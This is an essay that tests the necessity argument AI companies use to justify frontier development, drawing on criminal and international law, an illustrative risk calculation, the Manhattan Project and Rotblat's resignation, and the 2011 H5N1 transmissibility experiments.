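# "We had to build it": necessity as a defence of dangerous AI development

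## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

A necessity argument is a defence of building something dangerous because a good end required it, or because nothing else would have prevented a worse outcome. Physicists who joined the atomic bomb project in the 1940s made this argument about Nazi Germany, and virologists who made influenza strains more transmissible in the laboratory around 2011 made it about the next pandemic. More recently, it has become the usual way AI companies justify their work. Several of their founders use it to explain how a responsible person can build AI while thinking it could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control.

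Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, puts the argument about as plainly as anyone has. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that sets out how the company wants the model to behave, concede that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history and that Anthropic is developing it all the same. They call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave that position to developers who care less about safety. (A frontier model is one among the most capable in existence at the time.)

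That is a single sentence, and it takes several premises to turn it into a valid argument:

1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. Those developers are less careful, so AI from them alone carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
3. A careful company at the frontier lowers that risk, either because its own system is safer or because its presence changes how the others behave.
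4. No less dangerous course open to the company would lower the risk as much.
5. The danger the company adds by building is much smaller than the danger it removes.
6. A dangerous act is permissible when it prevents a much greater harm and nothing milder would.
7. Therefore the company may build.

Askell and colleagues state premise 1 as a condition ("if") and outline premises 2 and 3. The word "bet" hints at premise 5. The sentence leaves premises 4 and 6 unstated. Readers most easily miss premise 4 because the choice seems to be between building and standing aside, when a company worried about AI could also study other people's models, campaign for regulation, or build more slowly and further from the frontier.

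"Regardless" can mean two things here. It may mean regardless of what Anthropic does, or regardless of what anybody does. If five companies are racing, each can truthfully say that the other four would carry on without it, and yet all five could stop. Premise 1 needs only the claim about the single company, which is much easier to establish. But then the premise is true partly because the other four are reasoning in the same way. (Engineers and scientists use a close relative of this premise, the replaceability argument, about their own jobs.)

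### Three versions

The premises above state the "rival version" of the argument, which is that a worse actor, such as a careless company or a hostile state, would build it first. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, lists such reasons for building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work): less careful laboratories, competition from other nations (particularly China), and the fear of a world with several competing powerful AI systems.

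The benefit version of the argument is that a good end cannot be reached without the dangerous thing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts it in personal terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, delay will mean deaths that could have been prevented. But a defender of the benefit version still has to weigh those deaths against the harm that haste could cause, because building the technology later is nearly always an alternative. Amodei himself calls for slowing down in the same essay. It is consistent to believe that only AI will bring the cures and that they should arrive somewhat later than they could.

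In the study version, the dangerous thing must exist before anyone can study it or defend against it. AI researchers say that they cannot learn to control very capable models by experimenting on weak ones. *Labs should be explicit* says this reason holds only if some other factor will soon bring about the bigger models, a condition that people who give the reason often omit. Without that condition the argument is circular, since a company would be creating a danger in order to learn how to protect people from it. The study version therefore depends either on the rival version or on the danger arising naturally, as with a virus that might evolve in the wild.

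Speakers often combine two versions of the argument, one about benefits and one about rivals. Amodei uses both in one sentence, writing that not to build "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". It is fine to have two reasons, but a change in the facts can remove one of them. If a builder's rival drops out of the race, the benefits may still be a reason to build, but on their own they will usually justify far less haste.

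### Justification, excuse and unintended harm

Criminal lawyers distinguish justifications from excuses. A justification denies that the act was wrong in the circumstances. For example, someone who burns a neighbour's field to make a firebreak, and so saves a village, does the right thing. An excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies that the person deserves the blame, for example because of insanity or a threat that hardly anyone could have withstood. The distinction also affects what other people should do. Bystanders may help with a justified act, such as lighting the firebreak, but they shouldn't help with one that is only excused, and they have good reason to stop it if they can do so safely.

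AI companies need a justification rather than an excuse. Excuses suit people overwhelmed by events, and a company that raises billions of dollars, hires for years and publishes its reasons is not in that position. Yet *Labs should be explicit* offers companies a model statement that includes the words "We wish we didn't have to do this", which sounds like an excuse of having acted under pressure. The statement goes on to say that building reduces the chance of human extinction, which is a justification. The regret doesn't strengthen the defence, whether or not that claim is true.

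The argument is a lesser-evil justification, on which a normally wrong act is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm. Many people who approve of the firebreak would refuse to kill one person to save two, and some of them would waver if the number were a million. Philosophers disagree about how much greater the prevented harm must be, and about whether any amount can justify killing. Those who accept a threshold mostly agree that doing slightly more good than harm is not enough when the harm falls on someone who had no part in causing the problem. The victim still has a claim to compensation after the emergency, so someone owes the farmer for the crop even though burning the field was right.

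A builder may answer that they don't intend the harm. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, separates harm that a person intends, as an end or as a means, from harm that they merely foresee. For example, one pilot might bomb a munitions factory knowing that the blast will kill people living next door, while another might bomb the houses to spread terror. Under the doctrine, the second pilot acts wrongly but the first may be justified, even if the same number die. AI developers resemble the first pilot in this respect, because they neither want a catastrophe nor need one to achieve their aims.

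The doctrine of double effect helps builders only in part. It permits foreseen harm only if the good achieved is in proportion to it, and many modern versions add that the agent must make some sacrifice to reduce the harm. A builder who appeals to the doctrine must therefore still show proportion and have looked for alternatives. The appeal answers only the charge that the builder wants a disaster, which few critics make. Criminal law doesn't excuse danger just because it is unintended either. Recklessness roughly means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so saying "I knew it might happen but I didn't want it to" comes close to admitting recklessness unless the risk was justifiable on other grounds.

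The study version has an extra difficulty, because the dangerous object is itself the means of study. The virologist intends to make a transmissible virus, and only its escape would be an accident. Deterrent weapons are even harder to defend this way, because deterrence works by threatening to do the harm on purpose.

### What the law asks

Courts and legislators have long dealt with people who say they had no choice. Three legal texts, written for quite different purposes, contain most of the questions worth asking an AI developer who makes the same claim.

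The England and Wales High Court decided *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* in December 1884. The yacht *Mignonette* had sunk that summer, leaving four people in an open boat. After about twenty days, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, whose health was already failing. The survivors fed on his body until a ship picked them up four days later. According to LegalFly's case brief *R v. Dudley and Stephens (1884)*, a third man, Brooks, had refused to take part in the killing. The court convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder, and their death sentences were reduced to six months in prison.

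The facts were about as favourable to a plea of necessity as they could be. The jury found that the men would probably have died without eating the boy, and that he would probably have died before them. Lord Coleridge, who delivered the judgment, rejected the defence. He pointed out that a ship might have been a day away, which would have made the killing unnecessary, or might never have come, which would have made it useless. He also saw no more need to kill the boy than one of the men. He asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" and said that the defence's principle would leave that decision to "him who is to profit by it".

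The judgment's holding is narrower than its language suggests. Lord Coleridge excluded acts of war, and he saw no conflict with the commissioners on a draft criminal code, who had declined to say either that necessity is always a justification or that it never is.

American law reformers later wrote a more generous rule. Section 3.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures that the institute adopted in 1962, makes conduct justifiable if the actor believes it necessary to avoid a harm to himself or someone else, and if that harm is greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent. The legislature must not already have settled the conflict the other way. An honest belief in the need to act is enough to raise the defence. But the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the judge or jury decides which harm is the lesser,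 and the actor's own values don't count.

Section 3.02 also denies the defence to anyone who was reckless or negligent in creating the emergency, or in judging that the act was necessary, if recklessness or negligence is enough for the offence charged. A camper who carelessly starts a fire and then burns a farmer's field to stop it spreading can still use the defence if he is charged with burning the field on purpose, but not if he is charged with an offence that requires only carelessness. A neighbouring section preserves civil claims, so the farmer can still sue.

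The strictest of the three texts applies to states. It is Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, completed in 2001. *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (Sloane, 2012) reproduces it. A state may not plead necessity unless its act was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the duty it broke, or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the plea at all, whereas the careless camper would have kept part of the defence.

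Under Article 27, the original duty applies again once the emergency ends, and the question of compensation for losses stays open. The United Nations commentary on the articles describes such pleas as "a shield rather than a sword". It also puts the burden of proof on the state that makes the plea, partly because that state is often the only one that fully knows the facts.

Hungary tested most of these rules in 1989, when it stopped work on a system of Danube dams that a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia obliged it to build. It pleaded necessity, citing danger to the environment. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because it found that the dangers were too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. The court added that even a good plea would only have suspended the treaty, and the duty to build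 would have revived when the necessity passed. It did accept that a distant peril can count as "imminent" if its arrival is certain enough.

### The six tests

Put together, these texts yield six questions to ask about any builder who pleads necessity.

| Test | Question | Where the law asks it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Was the danger real and near? | Article 25, "grave and imminent peril" |
| Effect | Would building avert it? | *Dudley and Stephens*, on a killing that might have proved useless |
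| Alternatives | Was there a less harmful way? | Article 25, "only way" |
| Proportion | Was the harm risked smaller than the harm averted? | Section 3.02(1); Article 25, on the essential interests of others |
| Own contribution | Did the builder help create the emergency? | Section 3.02(2); Article 25(2) |
| Duration | Did the building stop when the reason lapsed? | Article 27 |

Lawmakers disagree about how near the threat must be. Section 3.02 does not mention imminence, but the Hawaii State Legislature added the word "imminent" when it adopted the section as *Choice of evils*. The Danube judgment, which deals with how certain the peril is, is probably the better guide for AI. Anthropic was candid about this uncertainty in *Core Views on AI Safety*, its 2023 statement of purpose. It said that AI on the scale of the industrial revolution might start to arrive within a decade, but also that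 almost everyone who has made this sort of claim about their own work has been wrong.

A builder can prepare for the question of duration at the start of a project. Under the Model Penal Code's rules on self-defence, a person who locks up an attacker must take all reasonable steps to end the confinement as soon as that is safe. *Labs should be explicit* asks AI companies to do the equivalent by naming in advance the specific, verifiable observations that would make them consider stopping. A later reviewer of the post wrote that none of the companies had given such an account, including Anthropic in *Core Views*.

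Lord Coleridge's question about who judges is missing from the table because it applies to every row. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks a similar question about AI. Replying to Amodei's call for a slower pace, Karpf observes that Amodei's company is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and talks of a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. Like the man in the boat, Anthropic stands to gain from the answer it gives, though this doesn't make Amodei's concern insincere. Builders often understand the technology better than anyone, which is the natural argument for letting them judge. The United Nations commentary shows that the law requires the party that knows the facts to produce them, but leaves the decision to somebody else.

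### Where the analogy with law is weak

Building a frontier model is mostly legal. Dudley and Stephens had killed someone and Hungary had broken a treaty, so in both cases there was a definite wrong for necessity to justify. The charge against an AI company is the moral one that it exposes other people to grave danger. Reasonable people dispute whether doing so is wrong when the danger would exist without the company.

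Courts also have the advantage of hindsight. By the time of the trial, everyone knew that a ship had come. An AI company must answer the six questions in advance, using probabilities, and the worst outcome may leave no one alive to hold a hearing. A plea of necessity also normally covers one act in one crisis, whereas an AI company renews its policy of development every year, in circumstances that its own products have changed.

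Sloane argues that necessity is notoriously open to abuse, and that legislatures and courts control it inside a country but international law has no reliable counterpart to them. AI companies deciding whether to train the next model face similarly weak checks, or weaker ones, since Hungary at least had to defend its plea in court.

The texts carry less authority than their tidy wording suggests. By the American Law Institute's count, thirty-four states had enacted new criminal codes by 1983 that drew on the Model Penal Code. But Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence like the Code's section 3.02, and that the states that did enact one restricted it. (Judges can still recognise the defence without a statute.) Sloane has similar doubts about Article 25. The International Court of Justice declared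 the rule to be customary law, citing only the commission's draft, and the commission then cited the court.

These are good reasons not to treat a failed test as a conviction, but they are weaker as reasons to ignore the questions. English judges dealing with murder, American reformers drafting a statute and international jurists thinking about treaties wanted different things from the law, yet their lists overlap a good deal.

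### A worked example

Premises 1, 3 and 5 are claims about probability, and a small calculation shows how they depend on one another. *The figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the real ones.*

Suppose that one rival might build powerful AI. Let q be the chance that it does, and r the chance of catastrophe if it does. With nobody else in the field,

risk = q · r

Now a more careful company enters. Let q′ be the chance that anyone builds, p the chance that the entrant leads if someone does, e the chance of catastrophe if the entrant leads, and r′ the chance of catastrophe if the rival leads while competing with the entrant. Then

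risk = q′ · [p · e + (1 − p) · r′]

If q = 0.8 and r = 0.20, the risk is 0.16. The entrant is twice as safe as the rival was, with e = 0.10, and has an even chance of leading. The outcome depends on how its arrival affects everyone else.

| | Chance anyone builds | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Entry speeds the race | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Entry steadies the race | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1125 |

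In the middle row, the newcomer's project makes it certain that someone will build, and the rival reduces its safety testing to keep up. The total is 1 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.175, so the world is more dangerous than before, although the newcomer is the safest company. In the last row, the rival copies the newcomer's precautions, and there is still a 10% chance that nobody builds, perhaps because the newcomer has persuaded governments to step in. The total is 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.075) = 0.1125.

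Anthropic calls the hopeful case the "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier leads its rivals to adopt safer practices. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development is not a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how developers train, test and restrain their models. He is surely right that r, in the terms used here, can change, but it can rise as well as fall, and in September he had himself warned that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. If q′ is 1 and the other figures stay as they are, entry does harm as soon as the rival's risk under competition passes 0.22, only two percentage points above its starting value.

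If the rival would have built "regardless", q was 1 and the starting risk was 0.20. Entry then lowers the risk to 0.175, even though the entrant and the rival behave just as they did when entry raised it. Entry lowers the risk whenever q is above 0.875. Two people could agree about everything the newcomer will do and still disagree about whether it should exist, because one thinks the rival had a four-in-five chance of building and the other thinks it was certain to build.

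It follows that a builder must not choose its own baseline, and the test of own contribution amounts to a rule about which baseline to use. If a company's earlier research, hiring or publicity pushed q from 0.8 towards 1, the company cannot fairly start the calculation at 1.

The entrant's chance of leading also matters. If p is 0.2 in the middle row instead of 0.5, the risk rises to 0.22, because a careful company that usually comes second mostly adds competition. The formula also favours the entrant by holding e fixed, even though the pressure that makes a rival cut corners affects the entrant too. It leaves out the benefits of AI and treats a catastrophe in five years as equal to one in thirty years.

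Even the favourable row may not satisfy premise 6. Of the 0.1125 risk that remains, 0.045 comes from the entrant's own system (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.10). The risk from the rival falls by 0.0925, from 0.16 to 0.0675, so the company removes about twice as much risk as it creates. That is more than enough if only the total matters, but a lesser-evil justification requires the harm averted to be *much* greater than the harm caused, and it isn't obvious that two to one is enough.

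### Consent

The calculation treats the risk as a single quantity and leaves out who bears it. Even if the favourable figures are correct, everyone on Earth lives with roughly a one-in-nine chance of catastrophe, part of it from the company's own work, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. Doctors may not enrol patients in a drug trial without asking, however good the drug looks, so anyone defending the company has to explain why it may expose the whole world to this risk without consent.

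A defender can say that people were already in danger, and that anyone given the choice would prefer a risk of 0.1125 to one of 0.16. This appeals to hypothetical consent, which medicine accepts in one setting, when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who would surely have said yes. But the surgeon guesses because the patient can't answer, whereas the public can answer through legislatures and elections, and AI companies have had years to ask. The way the choice is put is also a problem. Under the law of state responsibility, as the United Nations commentary explains, consent counts only if the person giving it had the authority to do so and was not coerced. "Accept our risk or face a worse one" is hard to refuse freely, and harder still if the company making the offer helped to create the worse risk.

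Applied without exception, the objection would also forbid driving and most power stations, because they impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them. People put up with those risks because they are small, because most people both impose them and gain from them, and because public authorities set the limits. Most people could gain from AI too, if the cures that Amodei hopes for arrive and reach everyone. But AI does badly on the other conditions. A few companies impose the risk on billions of people, and by the companies' own account the risk is large.

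The remaining option is consent through governments. Karpf asks for roughly this in objecting to an industry that polices itself, and Amodei also proposes legislation. Government consent would be a real improvement on a company's private judgment, but American legislators cannot consent on behalf of people in Nigeria or Indonesia, who would share in any catastrophe. No existing institution can give or withhold permission for everyone. The companies' defenders add, correctly, that a reckless rival won't ask permission either. Those who object on grounds of consent reply that this doesn't give the careful company permission.

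## The atomic bomb: a reason that lapsed before the weapon was finished

The scientists who first urged the United States to work on an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one. This is the rival version of the necessity argument, and few people who have used it since could point to such a frightening rival. Two chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938. In a letter dated 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein (1939) told President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He added that a Berlin institute where the son of a senior German official worked was repeating American experiments on uranium.

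Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had drafted the letter, and the economist Alexander Sachs delivered it that October, after war had begun in Europe. Roosevelt responded cautiously, setting up a Uranium Committee and giving it $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The full industrial effort began only on 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. This effort, later called the Manhattan Project, cost about two billion dollars and employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

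### What anyone could know in 1939

Einstein's evidence was thin, but he and Szilard had guessed correctly that Germany had a project. In *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026) date its beginning to April 1939, four months before the letter. In April 1945 the physicist Werner Heisenberg tested a reactor in the village of Haigerloch, and it failed to sustain a chain reaction. Park and colleagues modelled the reactor and found that it needed about twice as much uranium and 2.2 times as much heavy water, probably more of each than Germany had. The Americans used graphite instead of heavy water, but German graphite contained too much boron. Germany therefore could not have built a working reactor during the war, which rules out a plutonium bomb. The other route, enriching uranium, would have taken an industrial effort that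 Germany never began.

So the danger was much further off than Einstein feared. He later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*). This understandable regret doesn't show that he was wrong to write, because the threat test has to use the evidence available at the time, which is all anyone can act on. In 1939 Germany had the discoverers of fission, one of the world's best theoretical physicists, a supply of uranium and a government that nobody expected to show restraint. A reasonable person would have taken the danger seriously, and $6,000 was a small amount to spend on finding out more.

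The decision of 1942 to go into production needed stronger evidence. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, quotes a memo from that June by Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, Compton wrote, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and had started earlier, and the conclusion supported his request to speed up his own programme. The Germans did in fact know much the same physics, but that year they decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could afford, and that the Americans were unlikely to manage it either. (Other governments have since overestimated a rival's progress in a similar way.)

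Compton's fear was still reasonable, because he was guessing about a secret programme in an enemy country. But he also called for more intelligence work, and in 1943 the Allies began to get results.

### How the fear of Germany faded

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress towards a bomb. Its officers could trace Heisenberg's movements too easily for a serious weapons project, and they saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he would not treat the matter as settled. He wrote that reports of German raw material and of early interest among German scientists "must be explained away" first.

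Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. When he briefed some of them again in June, he described the race in the past tense. In late November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an intelligence mission that followed the invading armies, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems not to have accepted this until the following spring, when the Allies had seized Germany's nuclear materials and scientists.

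The date on which the original reason lapsed therefore depends on how much proof one demands. The army tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The reason had lapsed about eighteen months earlier by the British estimate, and more than seven months earlier by Goudsmit's. Someone who waited for Germany to surrender still had ten weeks before the test to reconsider. If fear of Germany was the project's only justification, it fails the duration test on all of these dates.

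Groves had some reason for caution, because if he had stopped too soon, the Germans might have destroyed London. But he required the doubters to prove that there was no German bomb, which was very hard to do from outside the country. The law of state responsibility instead puts the burden of proof on whoever pleads necessity. Wellerstein writes that for someone like Groves the possibility of a German bomb was so unacceptable that it "could be used to justify nearly anything".

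### Rotblat leaves

One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, did leave. He had started work on the bomb in Liverpool in 1939 and moved early in 1944 to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had wanted a bomb "in order that it should not be used", because if Hitler had one too, the threat of retaliation would deter him from using it.

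Rotblat's superiors planned to use the bomb rather than keep it as a deterrent. Deterrence works only if the enemy knows about the weapon, and the Americans kept theirs secret. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, wrote that the common objective throughout the war was "to be the first to produce an atomic weapon and use it". Of the two men's reasons for working on the bomb, only Rotblat's depended entirely on Germany.

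In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat (1985) describes what changed his mind. He recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and were dying in their thousands on the Eastern Front. The physicist Niels Bohr talked to him about the arms race that might follow the war. The work was also taking the Americans so long that Rotblat doubted Germany could be ahead. When he learned towards the end of the year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, "the whole purpose" of his being there ceased, and he asked to go home. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He refuted it, but they insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

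Rotblat asked why others who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would discuss the bomb's use after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to campaign against its use once there was peace. Others thought the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought most of their colleagues were content to let somebody else decide. Of these reasons, only the hope of saving lives could justify continuing the work, while the others just explain why people stayed.

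Historians have questioned parts of this story. In *The "Doubts" of General Groves*, Wellerstein (2012) reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, believes the project's managers pushed Rotblat out. Groves was worried about French scientists in the British team who wanted to return to Paris, where their old chief was a known communist. It suited James Chadwick, the head of the British mission, to remove everyone who wasn't British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in occupied Poland, and he had warned readers that his account left out personal matters of some importance. The historian Stan Norris, commenting on Wellerstein's post, pointed out that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner with Groves. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that papers in the archive are inconsistent with parts of Rotblat's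 account.

Norris's point weakens the dinner as an explanation for Rotblat's departure, but not the German explanation. Rotblat said in later interviews that he had been unhappy from the start, that he stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut, and that he resigned once he knew they hadn't. He placed his conversation with Chadwick in November, before the row over the French scientists surfaced in December, though that date rests on his own memory. Both motives may well have contributed. *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025) calls the departure "far more complicated" than the 1985 article suggests, "but no less noble".

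The dispute matters for judging Rotblat, but much less for judging his argument. If fear of Germany was the only reason to build the bomb, the work lost its justification when the fear did, whatever else was on his mind. It would also be unfair to blame his colleagues for failing to see this in 1944. Rotblat told the journalist Maurizi, in *Il mio no all'atomica*, that the intelligence was confidential and that the other scientists did not have it. Norris thinks that Groves tried to limit the news to keep them working. After Germany surrendered in May 1945 they had no such excuse, yet nobody else at Los Alamos walked out on moral grounds. (Employees of AI companies now face the same choice about whether to leave.)

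### The protests from Chicago

In 1945, scientists at Compton's laboratory objected to using the bomb rather than to finishing it. On 1 June, a committee under Stimson concluded that the army should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ten days later, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued for demonstrating it first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The report added that if Japan still refused to surrender, the United States could consider using the bomb with international and public approval.

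The Franck Report was chiefly concerned with what would come after the war. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it would find it hard to persuade others to ban it. Without an agreement, an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.) Those who doubted that an agreement was possible also had a reason to wait, because the United States could build up its stock before anyone else joined the race if it kept the bomb hidden.

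Franck and colleagues also answered people who thought it odd for scientists to build a weapon and then not want it tried. They wrote that the "compelling reason" for their speed had been fear of Germany. They replied to the argument that taxpayers would expect a return on their money by saying that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them, and that the public approved of this. A military censor blacked out one sentence of the report. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, deciphered it as a warning that early, unannounced use might lead other nations to "regard us as a nascent Germany", though he was not quite certain of the word "nascent".

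Stimson and his advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, found the report unpersuasive (Krepon, 2011). Szilard, who had helped to write it, then appealed to President Harry Truman. On 17 July, the day after the test, he and 69 co-signers wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) that they had feared an atomic attack on America, but that "with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted". They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities. An earlier draft, which Mitchell quotes in *The First Nuclear Protest*, had opposed any use in that phase of the war. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the army air force bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. It bombed Nagasaki three days later, and Japan announced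 its surrender on 15 August.

### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer gives the best-known account of how an emergency can justify terrible acts and then stop justifying them. He borrows Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for the rare case in which a country may override the rule against attacking civilians. The danger must be both imminent and of "an unusual and horrifying kind", far worse than an ordinary defeat.

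Walzer thinks Britain met both conditions between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany, but a 1941 study found that only a third of the aircraft that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The choice was roughly between bombing cities and not bombing at all. Walzer suggests, with some hesitation, that this might have justified bombing cities.

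But the British went on bombing cities almost until the end of the war, long after better navigation and powerful allies had given them other ways to fight. The blog post *'Supreme emergency' revisited* (2013) quotes Walzer as writing that the emergency "passed long before the British bombing reached its crescendo". Most of the German civilians killed in the raids died after the excuse no longer applied. By then the commanders were arguing instead that the raids would shorten the war and so save lives overall. Walzer rejects this argument even assuming it was true, because a favourable estimate of total deaths does not cancel civilians' rights.

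Walzer applies similar reasoning to Hiroshima. In his view, Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than the Nazis, so the Allies needed to defeat them but not to overthrow them. This is the weakest part of his case, because Japanese forces had killed millions of people in China. A defender of the bombing can accept his two conditions and argue that the situation of people under Japanese occupation met them. Even so, it would be hard to show that a Japanese victory was imminent in August 1945.

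Walzer's rule covers attacks on civilians, and building a weapon to deter Hitler is not an attack. Rotblat therefore needed a much weaker justification for working on the bomb in 1939 than Truman did for using it in 1945. Even if it is true that "we had to build it because of Hitler", that does not justify bombing Hiroshima.

### A new reason for the same bomb

Defenders of the project reply that it had a second reason, to end the war with Japan. Stimson goes further and claims that this second reason existed from the start. He wrote that in 1941 and 1942 it was vital that the Germans should not be first, but that a bomb would also be "a great new instrument for shortening the war". If so, the government was consistent in carrying on for the second reason after the first lapsed. Rotblat's colleagues would then fail the duration test, but Stimson would not.

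But Stimson's article is a late and partisan source. Officials worried about criticism of the bombing arranged it in 1947. McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it and Groves helped to edit it, according to an essay on Bunk, a history website. Evidence from the war years is mixed. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's scientific research, told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany, so he, at least, did not think the two purposes were interchangeable.

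The project's justification moved from the rival version of the argument to the benefit version. Changing reasons is not dishonest in itself. A town may start a dam to store drinking water and sensibly finish it for the electricity. But the new reason had to pass the tests by itself, on the facts of 1945, and this was harder than it had been for the old reason.

People were dying in the war every day, so the defenders can point to a real threat, though it was not an enemy with atomic bombs. Franck and colleagues had doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance, but Japan surrendered nine days after Hiroshima, which fits the defenders' case better. However, the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan during those nine days, and nobody can test whether Japan would have surrendered that August without the bombs or without the Soviet declaration.

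The case for necessity is weakest on the question of alternatives. Truman said that using the bombs on populated areas was the only way to shorten the war and save American lives. Columbia University's *The Atomic Bomb* notes that scholars still debate why his government left several alternatives untried. The government could have staged a demonstration, published fuller surrender terms, or waited to see the effect of a Soviet attack. Any of these might have failed, and more people would have died during a delay, including civilians under Japanese occupation. These are serious objections, but they show only that the alternatives were risky. To claim that there was no other way, Truman needed to show that they were hopeless. Stimson recalled that no responsible member of the government ever suggested to him that the bomb should not be used.

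Changing the reason halfway through also makes the test of proportion too easy to pass. By late 1944 the government had spent most of the money, so finishing the bomb was cheap compared with starting it. Roosevelt might never have approved a two-billion-dollar programme in 1942 just to end the war with Japan sooner, but the same reason could look sufficient once the factories were running. Economists would say he was right to ignore the money already spent. But the deaths in Hiroshima and the arms race were still to come, so a builder who switched reasons had to weigh all of that harm against the new reason alone.

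Someone also has to notice that the reason has changed. The few officials who knew in 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb did not want to stop, while most of the scientists who might have wanted to did not know. The United States kept making atomic bombs after Japan surrendered, by then because of the Soviet Union.

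## Laboratory-made flu viruses: could the same good be had more safely?

In 2011 two teams of virologists made versions of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets. They pointed to a natural threat, whereas the physicists of the Manhattan Project were racing an enemy. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, and it might one day evolve to pass easily from person to person. The virologists argued that they had to make such a virus to learn how to recognise and fight it, which is the study version of the necessity argument.

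Ron Fouchier led one team, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the University of Tokyo. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. Flu researchers use ferrets because flu spreads among them much as it does among people, though the match is imperfect. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that both teams wanted to find genetic markers of spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for those markers in wild viruses.

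Fouchier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". An American advisory board on biosecurity asked both teams to hold back their papers while it considered whether the details could help someone build a weapon. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Both papers were published during that year.

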